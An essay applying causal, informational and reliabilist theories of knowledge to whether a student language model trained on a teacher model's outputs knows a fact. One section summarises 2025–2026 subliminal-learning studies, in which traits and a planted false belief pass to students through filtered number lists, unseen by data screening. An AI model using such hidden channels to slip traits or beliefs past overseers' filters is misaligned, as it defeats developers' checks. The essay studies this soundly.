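A newspaper report of the opening of Mill Bridge fits Pattern 1. If the source had instead been an 1873 announcement that the railway company would open the bridge the following year, the company's plan would have caused both the announcement and the opening, and the student's answer would fit Pattern 2. But if the company had gone bankrupt and the town council had opened the bridge in 1874 for unrelated reasons, the announcement would have been right by coincidence, and nobody could have learned the date from it.

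### The unbroken chain

Goldman analyzes testimony as a Pattern 1 chain. A speaker sees that something is so, believes it, and asserts it because of that belief. The hearer infers from the assertion that the speaker believes it, then infers from that belief that it is so. Goldman calls this reasoning from effect back to cause "reconstructing" the chain. The hearer also relies on background beliefs, for example about the speaker's sincerity. Mattey, in *Causal Accounts of Knowledge*, adds that the hearer must at least take the speaker to be a competent judge of the matter.

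In the plain version of the Mill Bridge example, each step caused the next, from the opening through the newspaper, the page, the teacher and the article to the student. The newspaper and the page had disappeared by the time the student answered, but they were still among the causes of the answer, just as lightning causes thunder that arrives after the flash.

For a belief to be knowledge, the fact must cause it in an appropriate way. *An Application in Epistemology*, a seminar handout (Berker 2021), gives the example of a man who falls downstairs and hits his head. The blow leaves him with all sorts of wild beliefs, including the belief that he has just hit his head. The fact caused that belief, but we wouldn't call it knowledge.

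Real training data would probably mention a better-known bridge many times, in texts of very different quality. The theory handles this fairly well. Goldman discusses Keith Lehrer's example of Smith, who believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he believes that Jones does and that Brown does. Smith is wrong about Brown, but Goldman says he still knows that someone in the office owns a Ford, since one good connection is enough. So a student that trained on two articles about Mill Bridge, only one of which descended from the newspaper report, wouldn't lose its knowledge because of the other. The better article doesn't have to come first, either. Goldman compares a fact that begins to support an existing belief to a fifth leg that is slipped under a four-legged table and then helps to hold it up.

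### A teacher that guesses

Goldman uses an example to show that a true and well-supported conclusion can fall short of knowledge. A mountain erupted centuries ago and left lava around the countryside. A traveler who sees the lava and infers the eruption knows that it happened. In another version, somebody removes all the lava, and a century later a man who has never heard of the eruption puts new lava in the same places to make it look as if there had been one. A traveler who draws the same conclusion from the new lava is right but doesn't know, because the eruption didn't cause that lava to be there.

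A teacher can do what the second man did. Suppose that training on other texts has wiped out the history page's effect on the teacher's weights. The teacher is then asked for an article about the town's bridges. The article needs a year for the railway bridge, and the teacher writes "1874", which is as plausible as many others. The article is word for word the same as in the plain example, so the student ends up with identical weights and gives the same answer. On the causal theory, this student doesn't know the date, although the student in the plain example does. Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives the same explanation for a man who hears something true from a speaker who doesn't believe it. The man doesn't know it because its truth didn't cause the speaker to say it.

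Since the two students are identical, no test of either one could reveal which of them knows. Goldman would accept this, because he says he is giving the conditions under which a statement about knowledge is true, not a procedure for finding out whether those conditions hold.

The comparison with lava is too clean in one respect. The lava either comes from the eruption or doesn't, whereas a model's guess can depend on the page to some degree. Suppose the teacher would have given "874" a probability of 0.01 if it had never trained on the page, and that what remains of the page's influence raises this to 0.04. If it then writes "1874", the share of the probability that it owes to the page is

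(0.04 − 0.01) / 0.04 = 0.75

so the opening does seem to be a partial cause of the date in the article. Berker lists it among the theory's loose ends whether partial causation at each link is enough, or whether the knower has to reconstruct most of the partial causes. Few people would say that this student knows the date. But their reason would probably be that the teacher would have written some other year 24 times out of 25, and that is a complaint about reliability rather than causation.

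Even a pure guess may share a cause with the fact. If the teacher trained on texts about railway building in the county, it may have guessed a year in the 1870s because companies were building there then, which is also why Mill Bridge opened when it did. This looks like Pattern 2. It could connect the student's answer with the fact that the bridge opened in the 1870s, but not with the fact that it opened in 1874 specifically.

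### Two errors that cancel

In another of Goldman's cases, a reporter sees an event and reports it correctly, but a misprint adds the word "not" to the newspaper story. A reader overlooks the "not" and correctly believes that the event took place. An unbroken causal chain connects the event to this belief, since the reader wouldn't have formed it without the report. Goldman still denies that the reader knows the event took place. He requires the reader to reconstruct the chain without mistakes, though details may be left out, and this reader wrongly thinks that the paper printed what the reporter wrote.

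Suppose the teacher swaps two digits in the year the bridge opened and writes "1847" instead of "1874". Before the student trains on the article, a second model rewrites it as a quiz, makes a similar slip, and writes "1874". The bridge's opening in 1874 is still a cause of the student's answer, because it is the reason the second model had those digits to rearrange. But the student has the right date only by luck, like the newspaper reader.

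The theory excludes the newspaper reader because it requires correct reconstruction, but that requirement applies only to knowledge by inference. If the student acquired the date without reconstructing anything, the theory would need another ground for excluding the student. One such ground is that memory retains a belief somebody already had, while the quiz doesn't retain what was in the article. But that ground depends on looking at the whole chain, because nothing went wrong in the student's own training on the quiz.

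### Whether training is more like memory or inference

Goldman borrowed his last example from an unpublished manuscript of Harman's. Suppose Goldman once read in an encyclopedia, which he had good reason to trust, that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809, and has since forgotten where he read it. He can no longer offer any evidence for the date, but he argues that he still knows it, because memory has preserved the knowledge he gained by inference. Philosophers still argue over forgotten evidence, but if Goldman is right, a student's inability to name its source doesn't by itself show that it lacks knowledge.

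A student that doesn't know where its date came from would much more easily count as knowing the date if training were a kind of memory, because knowing by memory, unlike knowing by inference, doesn't require the knower to reconstruct the causal chain.

There is a decent case that what a model retains from training counts as memory in Goldman's sense. He identifies memory by standard examples, counts any process of the same kind, and leaves the details of the mechanism to scientists. In training, an encounter with some information alters a lasting internal state, which later yields the information on request, while the circumstances of the encounter are usually lost. Most people remember Lincoln's birth year in much the same way. It is also hard to find a step in training that looks like drawing a conclusion from evidence. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre trained models on a fact and then on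 its replacement, and the models went on accepting both answers, which would be odd if they had inferred which one was true.

However, Goldman holds that someone remembers a fact only if their earlier belief in it helps cause their present belief. The student had no belief about Mill Bridge before it was trained on the article. In the Lincoln example, too, memory only preserves what the person learned from the encyclopedia. So memory can connect the student's training on the article to its answer, through all the later adjustments to its weights, but it can't explain how the student acquired the date.

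Goldman holds that if a man perceives a fact, forgets it, and learns it again when somebody tells him, he knows it both times but isn't remembering it the second time. By similar reasoning, a teacher and a student linked by the article don't seem to count as one long memory, even when developers train a model on its own earlier outputs. This is clearer when the student is a different model.

The student didn't perceive the bridge either, so on Goldman's list only inference remains for the step at which it acquired the date. Goldman's broad use of "inference" makes this more plausible. In his example, he hears a fire engine and believes that there is a fire in the neighborhood, without stating any premises to himself. A model that separates real entities from fictional ones, as Sutradhar and Roger's original model did, might similarly treat an encyclopedic article as evidence about the world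 and a fantasy novel as evidence only about the novel. Nobody has shown that this happens when a model trains on a single article, but the absence of explicit reasoning doesn't rule it out.

If the student acquired the date by inference, then to know it, the student must have correctly reconstructed the important links in the causal chain. Goldman admits it is hard to say in general which links are important, but newspaper readers don't need to know how a printing press works. In source-in-view generation, the teacher is much like a press, so a student that attributes the article to the page's author might be omitting the teacher harmlessly. In from-memory generation, the teacher is more like a witness whose recollection might be faulty, and a reconstruction that omits the teacher leaves out the weakest link. If the student treats the article as the work of a historian who consulted the newspaper,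 which is natural when there is no sign that a model wrote it, its reconstruction is mistaken. On a strict reading of the theory, such a student doesn't know the date even in the plain example, where nothing went wrong.

The student also needs background beliefs, such as that articles of this sort are usually right about dates. Berker points out that these beliefs presumably have to be knowledge themselves, and that the theory has trouble explaining how anyone gets the first such belief. A person can at least check some articles against the things they describe, whereas a text-trained student can check them only against other text.

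Harman thinks the demand for reconstruction was a mistake. Nobody would know anything by inference if they had to reconstruct every detail, and everyone with a justified true belief would know if any connection were enough, since some connection between evidence and conclusion can always be found. He suggests moving the causal requirement into the inference. On his account, people infer explanations of the form "Y because X", and they know only if every conclusion essential to the inference is true. A student would then need to infer something that amounts to "the article gives 1874 because the bridge opened in 1874". That explanation is true in the plain example and false when the teacher guesses, and it doesn't require the student to know that a model wrote the article. If the student infers at all, Harman's version suits it better than Goldman's.

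Memory and inference may both be poor descriptions of how the student acquires the date. Small children learn their grandmother's name because somebody tells them. They don't seem to reason about the speaker's sincerity or competence, and hardly anyone would deny that they know the name. If so, Goldman's account of testimony asks too much of people, and his list needs another entry for simply taking in what one is told. A student could qualify under the same entry. Goldman left the list open on purpose, so the addition wouldn't contradict his theory. He even says that people might decide to count extrasensory perception as a source of knowledge if scientists established beyond doubt that physical facts could cause beliefs without the standard perceptual processes.

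### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though the outputs have no apparent connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the cat.

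How often the student names the cat depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as teacher and student, with 25,800 lists of numbers. When they trained all the student's weights, it named the cat 3 per cent of the time. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. With the most restricted version of LoRA, the student named the cat 87 per cent of the time. Training all the weights also produced strong transfer when they used 500,000 lists. That result counts against the view of Nief and colleagues, who had concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA, partly because it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

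A student can't know a fondness for cats, because it is a preference and not a fact about the world. Two later experiments come closer to testing knowledge. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested eight whole statements, including the false one that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple. Instructing the teacher to repeat a statement had no effect on the student. So they computed a steering vector, a fixed pattern that pushes the model toward the statement when added to its internal activations, and had the teacher write 10,000 lists of numbers with the vector added. In all four models they tried, training on the lists raised the probability the student gave the statements, though it remained low. They also recovered a vector close to the original from the lists alone. When they added the recovered vector to an untrained copy of Qwen and asked it neutral questions, it replied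 that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a student model could learn something from a teacher model's outputs that it had no other way of learning. They set up a small neural network with random weights, which turned four numbers into four others by an arbitrary rule, and trained the teacher on 50,000 examples of the network's behaviour. The teacher then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 everyday requests. The researchers removed every text that contained a digit or a word from the task. They trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on the remaining texts, then asked it to predict the network's outputs. Its predictions accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for the best simple linear formula. A student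 trained only on the teacher's words, without the probabilities, accounted for none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four numbers.

Training a student on the teacher's words alone was enough for an easier task. The same team trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 per cent to 44.1 per cent, and to 59.8 per cent when the team adjusted only the weights of the attention layers in both models. A student trained on an ordinary model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6 per cent.

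Researchers disagree about how the effect works. One proposal is that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of certain unrelated numbers. Another is that the effect depends on the few positions in a list where teachers with different biases would write different numbers. The meaning of the numbers doesn't seem to matter. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both models, and transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. How closely the two models are related does seem to matter a great deal. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model from a different family on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.8 before training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different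 models is possible when the requests cover a wide range of subjects. But Feng and colleagues report that the data in such cases kept faint traces of the preference, which people could often spot by reading, so this may just be ordinary learning from text.

Suppose a teacher has the date Mill Bridge opened in its weights but writes only lists of numbers. A closely related student trains on those lists and begins to answer "1874". None of the experiments tried this with an obscure date, and the results for Obama suggest that the effect would be weak. But if it happened, the opening of the bridge would be a cause of the student's answer, through a causal chain as continuous as the one through the article. Would the student then know when the bridge opened?

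The student trained on numbers couldn't have remembered the date or inferred it, since nothing in the lists is recognizable as evidence about a bridge. So Goldman's theory doesn't settle whether this student knows the date unless somebody extends the list of appropriate processes. If the list included any process that carries information from a fact to a belief, the student would count as knowing, and so would people with extrasensory perception, if there are any. A more cautious extension would require each link either to express the fact or to serve as evidence from which the knower infers it. Under that requirement, the student trained on the article would know the date, but the one trained on numbers would not. This restriction seems to match how people ordinarily talk about learning from others, though Goldman did not make it.

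Subliminal learning can also make it hard to rule out a causal connection. Even if a developer searches a student's training data and finds no mention of a bridge, facts about the bridge may have affected the student. If the teacher and student come from different model families, the developer can usually still rule this out.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues tested a student whose teacher preferred wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when its instructions opened with the sentence used in training, and in 12.9 per cent when they were blank. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 per cent. If a student gave the bridge's date only after a particular opening sentence, we would have the same reason to doubt that it believed the date as we have with the claims that Sutradhar and Roger could switch on with a tag.

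### Objections to the theory and a defense of it

Pattern 2 may count far too many true beliefs as causally connected to the facts that make them true. The Big Bang is presumably a common cause of nearly every fact and nearly every belief, so nearly every true belief would qualify. Berker answers on Goldman's behalf that hardly anyone has reconstructed the links between the Big Bang and their beliefs. That reply works for people, but it makes it harder to defend the claim that the student knows, because the student may not have reconstructed the links from Mill Bridge to its answer either.

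General facts raise a different problem. The fact that all men are mortal doesn't cause any particular death, so it isn't clear how it could cause anyone's belief in it. Goldman therefore counts logical connections as part of the chain, on the principle that if x is logically related to y, and y causes z, then x causes z. Harman objects that any two facts are logically related, because their conjunction entails both. Berker adds a counterexample in which he drops a piece of chalk and it breaks. The fact that he dropped the chalk and there are infinitely many primes entails that he dropped the chalk, so Goldman's principle implies that this combined fact caused the chalk to break, though the infinity of primes had no part in breaking it. Berker proposes replacing logical connection with grounding, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts that make it hold. The belief that someone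 in the room owns a dog can then be knowledge if it rests on a belief about Ellie, who is in the room and owns a dog, which makes the first belief true.

This matters because students often generalize. A student might say that every bridge in the town is made of stone, though no single event caused them all to be. On Berker's version, the student could know this by basing the claim on what it has learned about each bridge. A student that says it only because most old bridges are made of stone wouldn't know it, even if it was right.

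Goldman excluded mathematics from his causal theory because he thought the traditional analysis was adequate there. The theory therefore does not address whether a student model knows the mathematics in a teacher's solutions. Philosophers of mathematics have nevertheless used the idea that knowledge requires a causal connection to ask how anyone could know anything about numbers if they exist but have no effects.

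Harman also argues that knowledge doesn't always need a causal connection. In his example, Omar dies of a heart attack in the street, and a madman later cuts off his head. A passer-by who sees the headless body knows that Omar is dead, although the beheading didn't kill him and his death didn't cause the beheading. Similarly, suppose that the railway closed the line over Mill Bridge in 1960 for lack of passengers, and that a flood carried the bridge away five years later. A student trained on a report of the flood, but on nothing about the closure, could surely know that no trains cross Mill Bridge today, although the closure had already stopped them.

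Goldman gave up the causal theory in 1976. A belief can be properly caused by the fact it is about and still be true by luck, as in his example of a driver who sees the only real barn in a district full of fakes. According to Mattey, he abandoned the specific analysis but kept its general approach, and by 1979 he was explaining justified belief by the reliability of the processes that cause it. Berker says that causal theories now have virtually no defenders among epistemologists.

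Sullivan (1994), an exception, argues in *Goldman's early causal theory of knowledge* that the theory is much more defensible than its critics or Goldman recognized, and that resources inside and outside it can meet many of the objections, including Harman's. Berker's own repair also keeps much of the theory, since it still requires the structure of a person's beliefs to mirror that of the facts.

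The date Mill Bridge opened is a particular, empirical fact about the past, so the objections about general and mathematical facts do not affect the theory's verdict on it. In the case of the teacher that guesses, the theory also gives a convincing explanation of why two identical students could differ in what they know. Goldman's worry about luck is more damaging. A teacher might copy this date correctly from the page but get most such dates wrong, and the causal chain from the opening to the student's answer would be just as continuous as if the teacher never made mistakes.

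## How much information survives repeated copying

Nobody could learn when Mill Bridge opened from a teacher that gets most such dates wrong, even if it copied this one correctly, because the year it gives hardly narrows down the possibilities. The philosopher Fred Dretske's theory in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) explains why. On his view, a believer knows a fact only if what reaches them carries the information that the fact holds, and it isn't enough that the fact caused the belief.

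### What a signal has to carry

Dretske counts almost anything as a signal, including fingerprints, a ringing telephone and the reading on a gauge. A signal carries the information that p if and only if

P(p | signal, k) = 1 and P(p | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. So a fuel gauge carries the information that there is some gas left only if, given the reading, the probability that there is some left is 1. It follows that p has to be true, and Dretske says that false information is no more a variety of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

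The probability also has to reflect a lawful connection, not a coincidence. Dretske's thermometer carries the information that his room is at 72°F. It carries no information about another room that also happens to be at 72°F, because it would give the same reading if that room were colder. Like Goldman's theory, Dretske's definition therefore excludes the teacher that guesses "1874", but it also excludes the teacher that is usually wrong.

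The information a text carries can depend on k. Suppose the only information in an article is that Mill Bridge opened a year after the town's station. The article carries the bridge's opening date only for a student that has already learned that the station opened in 1873.

Dretske then defines knowledge as belief that the corresponding information causes. Information is abstract, so he has to explain how it could cause anything. His example is a friend who has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe your friend has arrived, the information has caused your belief, because the pattern carries that information. If any knock would have convinced you, you don't know your friend is there, even though you're right.

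The student knows the date only if its answer depends on the digits in the article. If training on any article about a Victorian railway bridge would have led it to answer "1874", it doesn't know the date, however good this article was. A developer could check by training a second copy of the student on the same article with "1876" in place of "1874". If the second copy answered "1876", that would show that the answer depends on the digits.

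Dretske limited this definition of knowledge to perception, such as seeing that something is a dog, so applying it to a student model extends it. But it gives an answer in a case that Goldman's list of appropriate processes left open. If lists of numbers carried the date the bridge opened, and the patterns that carried it produced the student's answer, the student would know the date without having trained on any text about the bridge.

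### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gives three reasons for the strict requirement of a probability of 1. One is what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect photocopy of a perfect photocopy loses no information. Similarly, if the student's answer carries the information that the article gives 1874, and the article carries the information that the bridge opened in 1874, then the answer also carries the information that the bridge opened in 1874.

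Any threshold below 1 breaks the principle. Suppose a signal needs a probability of only 0.9, and each of two links manages 0.91. If errors at one link are independent of errors at the other, and a second error never repairs the first, the probability across both is

0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.83

which is below the threshold. Each link has passed the information on, and yet it hasn't arrived.

Dretske's second reason is that a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying both together. An article could carry the bridge's date and its architect, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the two together. His third reason is that any lower number would be arbitrary. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, knowing what is in the bag isn't enough to know that a ball drawn at random is red, and there is no obvious number of red balls between 94 and 100 at which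 that changes.

One objection is that no real channel reaches a probability of 1, so if knowledge required a perfect channel, nobody would know anything from newspapers either. A newspaper can misprint a date, a website volunteer can mistype it, and a language model assigns some probability to almost every token.

Dretske answers that people always calculate these probabilities with some conditions held fixed. Engineers describe a good voltmeter as a noiseless channel even though its spring could weaken or break. He calls the fixed conditions the channel conditions and sets the probability of departures from them at 0. If every logical possibility counted, everything would be noise, just as no refrigerator would be empty if dust and molecules counted as contents. He admits that deciding what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic, and says the same of the concept of knowledge.

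The reply works less well for a model that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If the teacher gives "873" a probability of 0.04, it will write the wrong year about once in 25 attempts even when it is working normally. This is closer to Dretske's case of the twins Jimmy and Johnny than to a voltmeter's spring turning to putty. Someone who sees Jimmy come home can't know that it's Jimmy if it could have been Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home that early.

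A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but this makes the teacher consistent, not necessarily correct. It must still be true that the teacher would have written "1876" if the bridge had opened in 1876. A model that rewrites a page might meet that standard if the channel conditions are interpreted generously, but a model that writes about an obscure bridge from memory probably couldn't.

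Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, raises a problem even for a perfect channel. If a signal makes p certain and p entails q, it makes q certain too. For example, if Mill Bridge opened in 1874, then it didn't open in 1847 with the teacher swapping the digits. So an article that carries the date also seems to carry the information that the teacher didn't make this mistake, and it's hard to see how an article could inform anyone of that. Dretske wanted to avoid this result, since he held that we can know ordinary things without knowing that every skeptical story about them is false. Jäger argues that requiring a probability of 1 commits him to it anyway, at least when q wasn't already certain. Someone could reply that the channel conditions had already ruled out the mistake, but then the student's knowledge rests on an assumption about its teacher that the article doesn't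 support. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) concludes that Dretske's theory needs some form of justification, which he had designed it to do without.

### The data processing inequality

A theorem from communication theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on copying that doesn't depend on anyone's definition of knowledge. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another on average:

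I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Let X be the year the bridge opened, Y the year in the teacher's article, and Z the student's answer. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

However the student processes the article, it can't get more information about the opening than the article contains. When X affects Z only through Y, I(X; Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z). The last term is the information Y would still give about X to someone who already had Z. It can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y).

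Suppose the bridge seemed equally likely to have opened in any of the 64 years from 1840 to 1903. Learning the exact year then provides log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information. If the article gives the right year 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise one of the other 63 at random, it supplies an average of 4.93 bits. If the student reproduces the article's year with the same accuracy, the student's answer supplies an average of 4.16 bits.

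The limit applies only when the student can get information about the fact only from the teacher. In the bridge example, nothing else in the student's training data mentions the bridge, but histories of the railways would still carry some information about when anyone could have built a railway bridge. If the teacher had written "1784", a student trained on those histories could reject that year, because there were no steam trains yet, and might even work out which digits the teacher had swapped. The article would then no longer be the only link between the bridge's opening and the student's answer.

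Keeping all the information doesn't guarantee a true answer either. If a teacher swapped the last two digits of every year it wrote, its articles would lose no information, since anyone who knew about the swap could reverse it. But a student trained without that knowledge would answer that Mill Bridge opened in 1847 instead of 1874. The inequality also applies only to averages. Dretske points out that one can average how much information two messages carry, but there is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. The inequality therefore limits how much students can learn about bridges' dates on average, but it doesn't determine whether a particular student learned the date of Mill Bridge.

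### Locke's copy of a copy

In *Of the Degrees of Assent*, a chapter of his seventeenth-century *Essay*, Locke approves of a rule of English law under which courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but not a copy of that copy, however credible its witnesses. He concludes that testimony in general gets weaker with each remove from the original. He had noticed that many people thought, on the contrary, that opinions gained authority as they got older.

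The simplest calculation supports him. If each link keeps the date with probability r, independently of the others, and no later error undoes an earlier one, then n links keep it with probability

rⁿ

For r = 0.99 and n = 10 this is 0.90. For r = 0.95 it is 0.60. To keep the date with probability 0.99 over ten links, each link could fail only about once in a thousand times. The Mill Bridge chain has five links: from the opening to the newspaper, then to the page, the teacher's weights, the article and the student. At 0.99 each, the date arrives with probability 0.95. If four of them are that good but the teacher recalls such dates only 70 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 0.67. In a chain this short, one bad link matters far more than the number of links. (Researchers have begun to measure such losses in real chains of models.)

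In 1699 the Scottish mathematician John Craig tried to calculate how long the evidence for Christianity would last. *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne*, the French translation of his Latin book, treats the mind as a moving body and arguments as forces that push it. Each witness in a chain of testimony adds the same amount of suspicion. Suspicion also grows with the square of the time that has passed, like the distance a stone falls.

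Craig concluded that the evidence for the gospels would eventually run out and that the Second Coming had to happen before then. MacTutor's *John Craig*, an online biography, gives the year as 3144. Laplace, who thought the analysis faulty, put it 1454 years after Craig was writing, which would be 3153 if Craig wrote in the year he published. Someone with only these two reports couldn't tell which, if either, has Craig's date right. The biography also mentions a kinder modern reading by Stephen Stigler, in which Craig's "probability" is the logarithm of how likely the testimony would be if the event had happened divided by how likely it would be if it hadn't. When that logarithm reaches zero, the testimony is equally likely either way, so it no longer carries any information about the event.

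Laplace's own method is much closer to the modern one. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he imagines a report passing through twenty witnesses, each 9/10 reliable, and finds that the probability that it is true drops below 1/8. He compares this loss to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass, and complains that historians haven't paid enough attention to it.

His technical treatment also allows for errors that cancel. Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, considers an urn of m numbered tickets. One witness sees the number drawn and tells a second, who tells a third, and so on. A witness who misreports picks any of the other numbers at random, so may hit on the right one by accident. With the same r at every link, the probability that the last report is true is

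1/m + [(m − 1)/m] × [(mr − 1)/(m − 1)]ⁿ

For a yes-or-no question (m = 2) with r = 0.95 and ten links, this gives 0.67, compared with 0.60 from the simple product. The extra 7 percentage points come from chains in which one mistake undid another, so the last report is right by luck. For a year chosen from 64, the two figures agree to within about 0.001, so the simple product is good enough for dates as long as the errors are random. Laplace admits that they may not be, since some tickets resemble the drawn one more than others do. A teacher model that swaps digits, for example, would produce some wrong years more often than others.

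As the chain gets longer, the result approaches 1/m, the chance of the number before anyone reported it. A student far down the chain might still sometimes answer "1874", but no more often than if the newspaper had never existed.

### Hume's printers and Coady's doubts

People aren't gradually losing their grounds for believing that Julius Caesar existed, though these calculations seem to imply that they are. David Hume took up this problem in *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his *Treatise*, because it could undermine his own theory of belief. He held that belief is a kind of liveliness that ideas get from present impressions, and that some of it is lost at each step of an argument. Ancient history reaches us through an enormous number of steps, so by his theory we should no longer believe it.

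Hume thinks historical evidence can survive repeated copying because the links in the chain are all alike. Each printed edition is made from the one before, and all depend on the fidelity of printers and copyists. Once we know one step we know them all, and the mind runs along them without weighing each one. He concedes that all history would eventually lose its force if every link were merely probable, but he denies that we should think of the links that way.

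Taken literally, this explains why people stay confident but doesn't show that they should. It does contain a better argument, though. The product rⁿ assumes that each link fails independently. Suppose instead that we are 95 per cent sure that modern printing never garbles dates, and that if it does garble them, it would have ruined this one early on. Then after ten editions our confidence in the date is still 0.95, not 0.60, because all ten copies depend on the same assumption about printing.

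Some chains of models repeat the same operation. A model that can copy a four-digit year from a page into a quiz does the same thing when it copies the year from the quiz into a dialogue, so a tenth rewriting may be hardly riskier than the first, although random slips would still accumulate. Hume's reply doesn't cover the chain in the bridge example. He says himself that a long chain could not preserve belief to the end if its parts all differed and the mind had to consider each separately. The date of Mill Bridge passed through a reporter, a website volunteer, two training runs and an act of recall, and being confident in one of these steps gives little reason to be confident in the others.

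Hume says we learn from experience that copyists are faithful. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady read him as a global reductionist, someone who thinks that trust in testimony must rest entirely on perception, memory and induction. Coady found that position untenable, as O'Brien (2020) describes in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*. Coady's well-known complaint is that hardly anyone has personally checked enough reports against the facts. This is a problem for the reply about printers, since most of what people believe about old printing houses comes from books. O'Brien thinks Coady misread Hume, and argues from the *Treatise*'s discussion of history that Hume was not a reductionist.

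Coady devoted a chapter of *Testimony* (1992) to rejecting the idea that history must disappear. The calculations for a single line of witnesses don't show that it must, because hardly any important event has come down to us through a single line.

### Several copies that agree

*A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, published anonymously in the same year as Craig's book and now credited to the clergyman George Hooper, treats a report passed from person to person like money due in the future, which is worth less the longer the wait. If each reporter keeps 100/106 of the certainty, about half is left after twelve reporters. If ten such chains of reporters agree, Hooper puts the certainty at 1023/1024. He thought a written copy could last a century or more and that each recopying lost only about one part in a hundred of the certainty, so even a single chain of copies would take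 at least seven thousand years to fall to half.

Hooper's rule for combining witnesses is too simple. On a yes-or-no question, two people who are each right half the time are no better than two coins, even if they agree, whereas his rule would give them 3/4. Laplace's formula for two witnesses corrects this by asking how likely they would be to agree on something false:

y² / [y² + (1 − y)²/(m − 1)]

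where y is the probability that each is right. Two ten-link chains at 0.60 that agree on a year out of 64 are right 99.3 per cent of the time, because two random errors would rarely produce the same year. If the only likely mistake were to swap 1874 and 1847, there would in effect be two candidates, and agreement would raise the figure only to 69 per cent.

When copies disagree, one can take the majority. If five independent copies each have the date right with probability 0.9, the chance that at least three of them do is

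10(0.9³)(0.1²) + 5(0.9⁴)(0.1) + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

Taking a majority vote at every stage of a chain slows the decay a great deal. If each copy keeps the date with probability 0.9, the date survives ten stages of single copying with probability 0.35. If each stage instead makes five fresh copies of the previous stage's answer and takes the majority, the probability is 0.92.

Whether training on five articles works like a majority vote depends on how the student picks its answer. Suppose it learns to give each year a probability equal to that year's share of the articles. If it always answers with the most probable year, it benefits from the majority. If it instead draws its answer at random in those proportions, it is right 90 per cent of the time on average, the same as if it had trained on one article.

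The gain disappears if the five copies share a single error. If five teachers trained on the same history page and it gave "1847", they will all write "1847", and the majority is no more reliable than the page. Laplace notes that agreement counts for much less if the witnesses could have heard one another. Locke had earlier argued that a claim resting on one witness gains nothing when hundreds of people repeat it, and he thought the repetition weakened it. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so even five articles from unrelated teachers may provide fewer than five independent votes.

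Hume's confidence is therefore justified for Caesar, because people can compare many separate lines of evidence. The evidence for an obscure bridge is much closer to Locke's single witness. Even if a thousand teachers had rewritten the history page before it disappeared, all their versions would still have come from one newspaper report.

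## Reliability and luck in model-to-model learning

The date of Mill Bridge can reach the student intact through the whole chain even if the teacher gets many other dates wrong. Reliabilists think those other mistakes matter because, in their view, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Whether the student's belief is justified therefore depends partly on how often similar beliefs are true.

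### Goldman's recursive theory

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observes that guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalization produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually produce justified ones. He proposes that reliability explains the difference, since the first three processes often lead to error and the last three mostly lead to truth.

Goldman uses "process" to mean a general way of turning inputs into beliefs. It has to be general because a single event can't be right 80 per cent of the time. He sets no minimum rate of true beliefs, and a process doesn't have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one far away.

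Some processes work on beliefs that a person already has. If someone misreads a plaque as "1847" and remembers that year perfectly, their memory isn't at fault. Goldman therefore requires only conditional reliability of memory and reasoning, which a process has when enough of its output beliefs are true provided that its input beliefs are true. His theory has three parts:

- *Base clause.* If a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs produces a belief, the belief is justified.
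- *Recursive clause.* If a process that does take beliefs as inputs produces a belief, the belief is justified provided that the process is at least conditionally reliable and the input beliefs are themselves justified.
- *Closure clause.* No other beliefs are justified.

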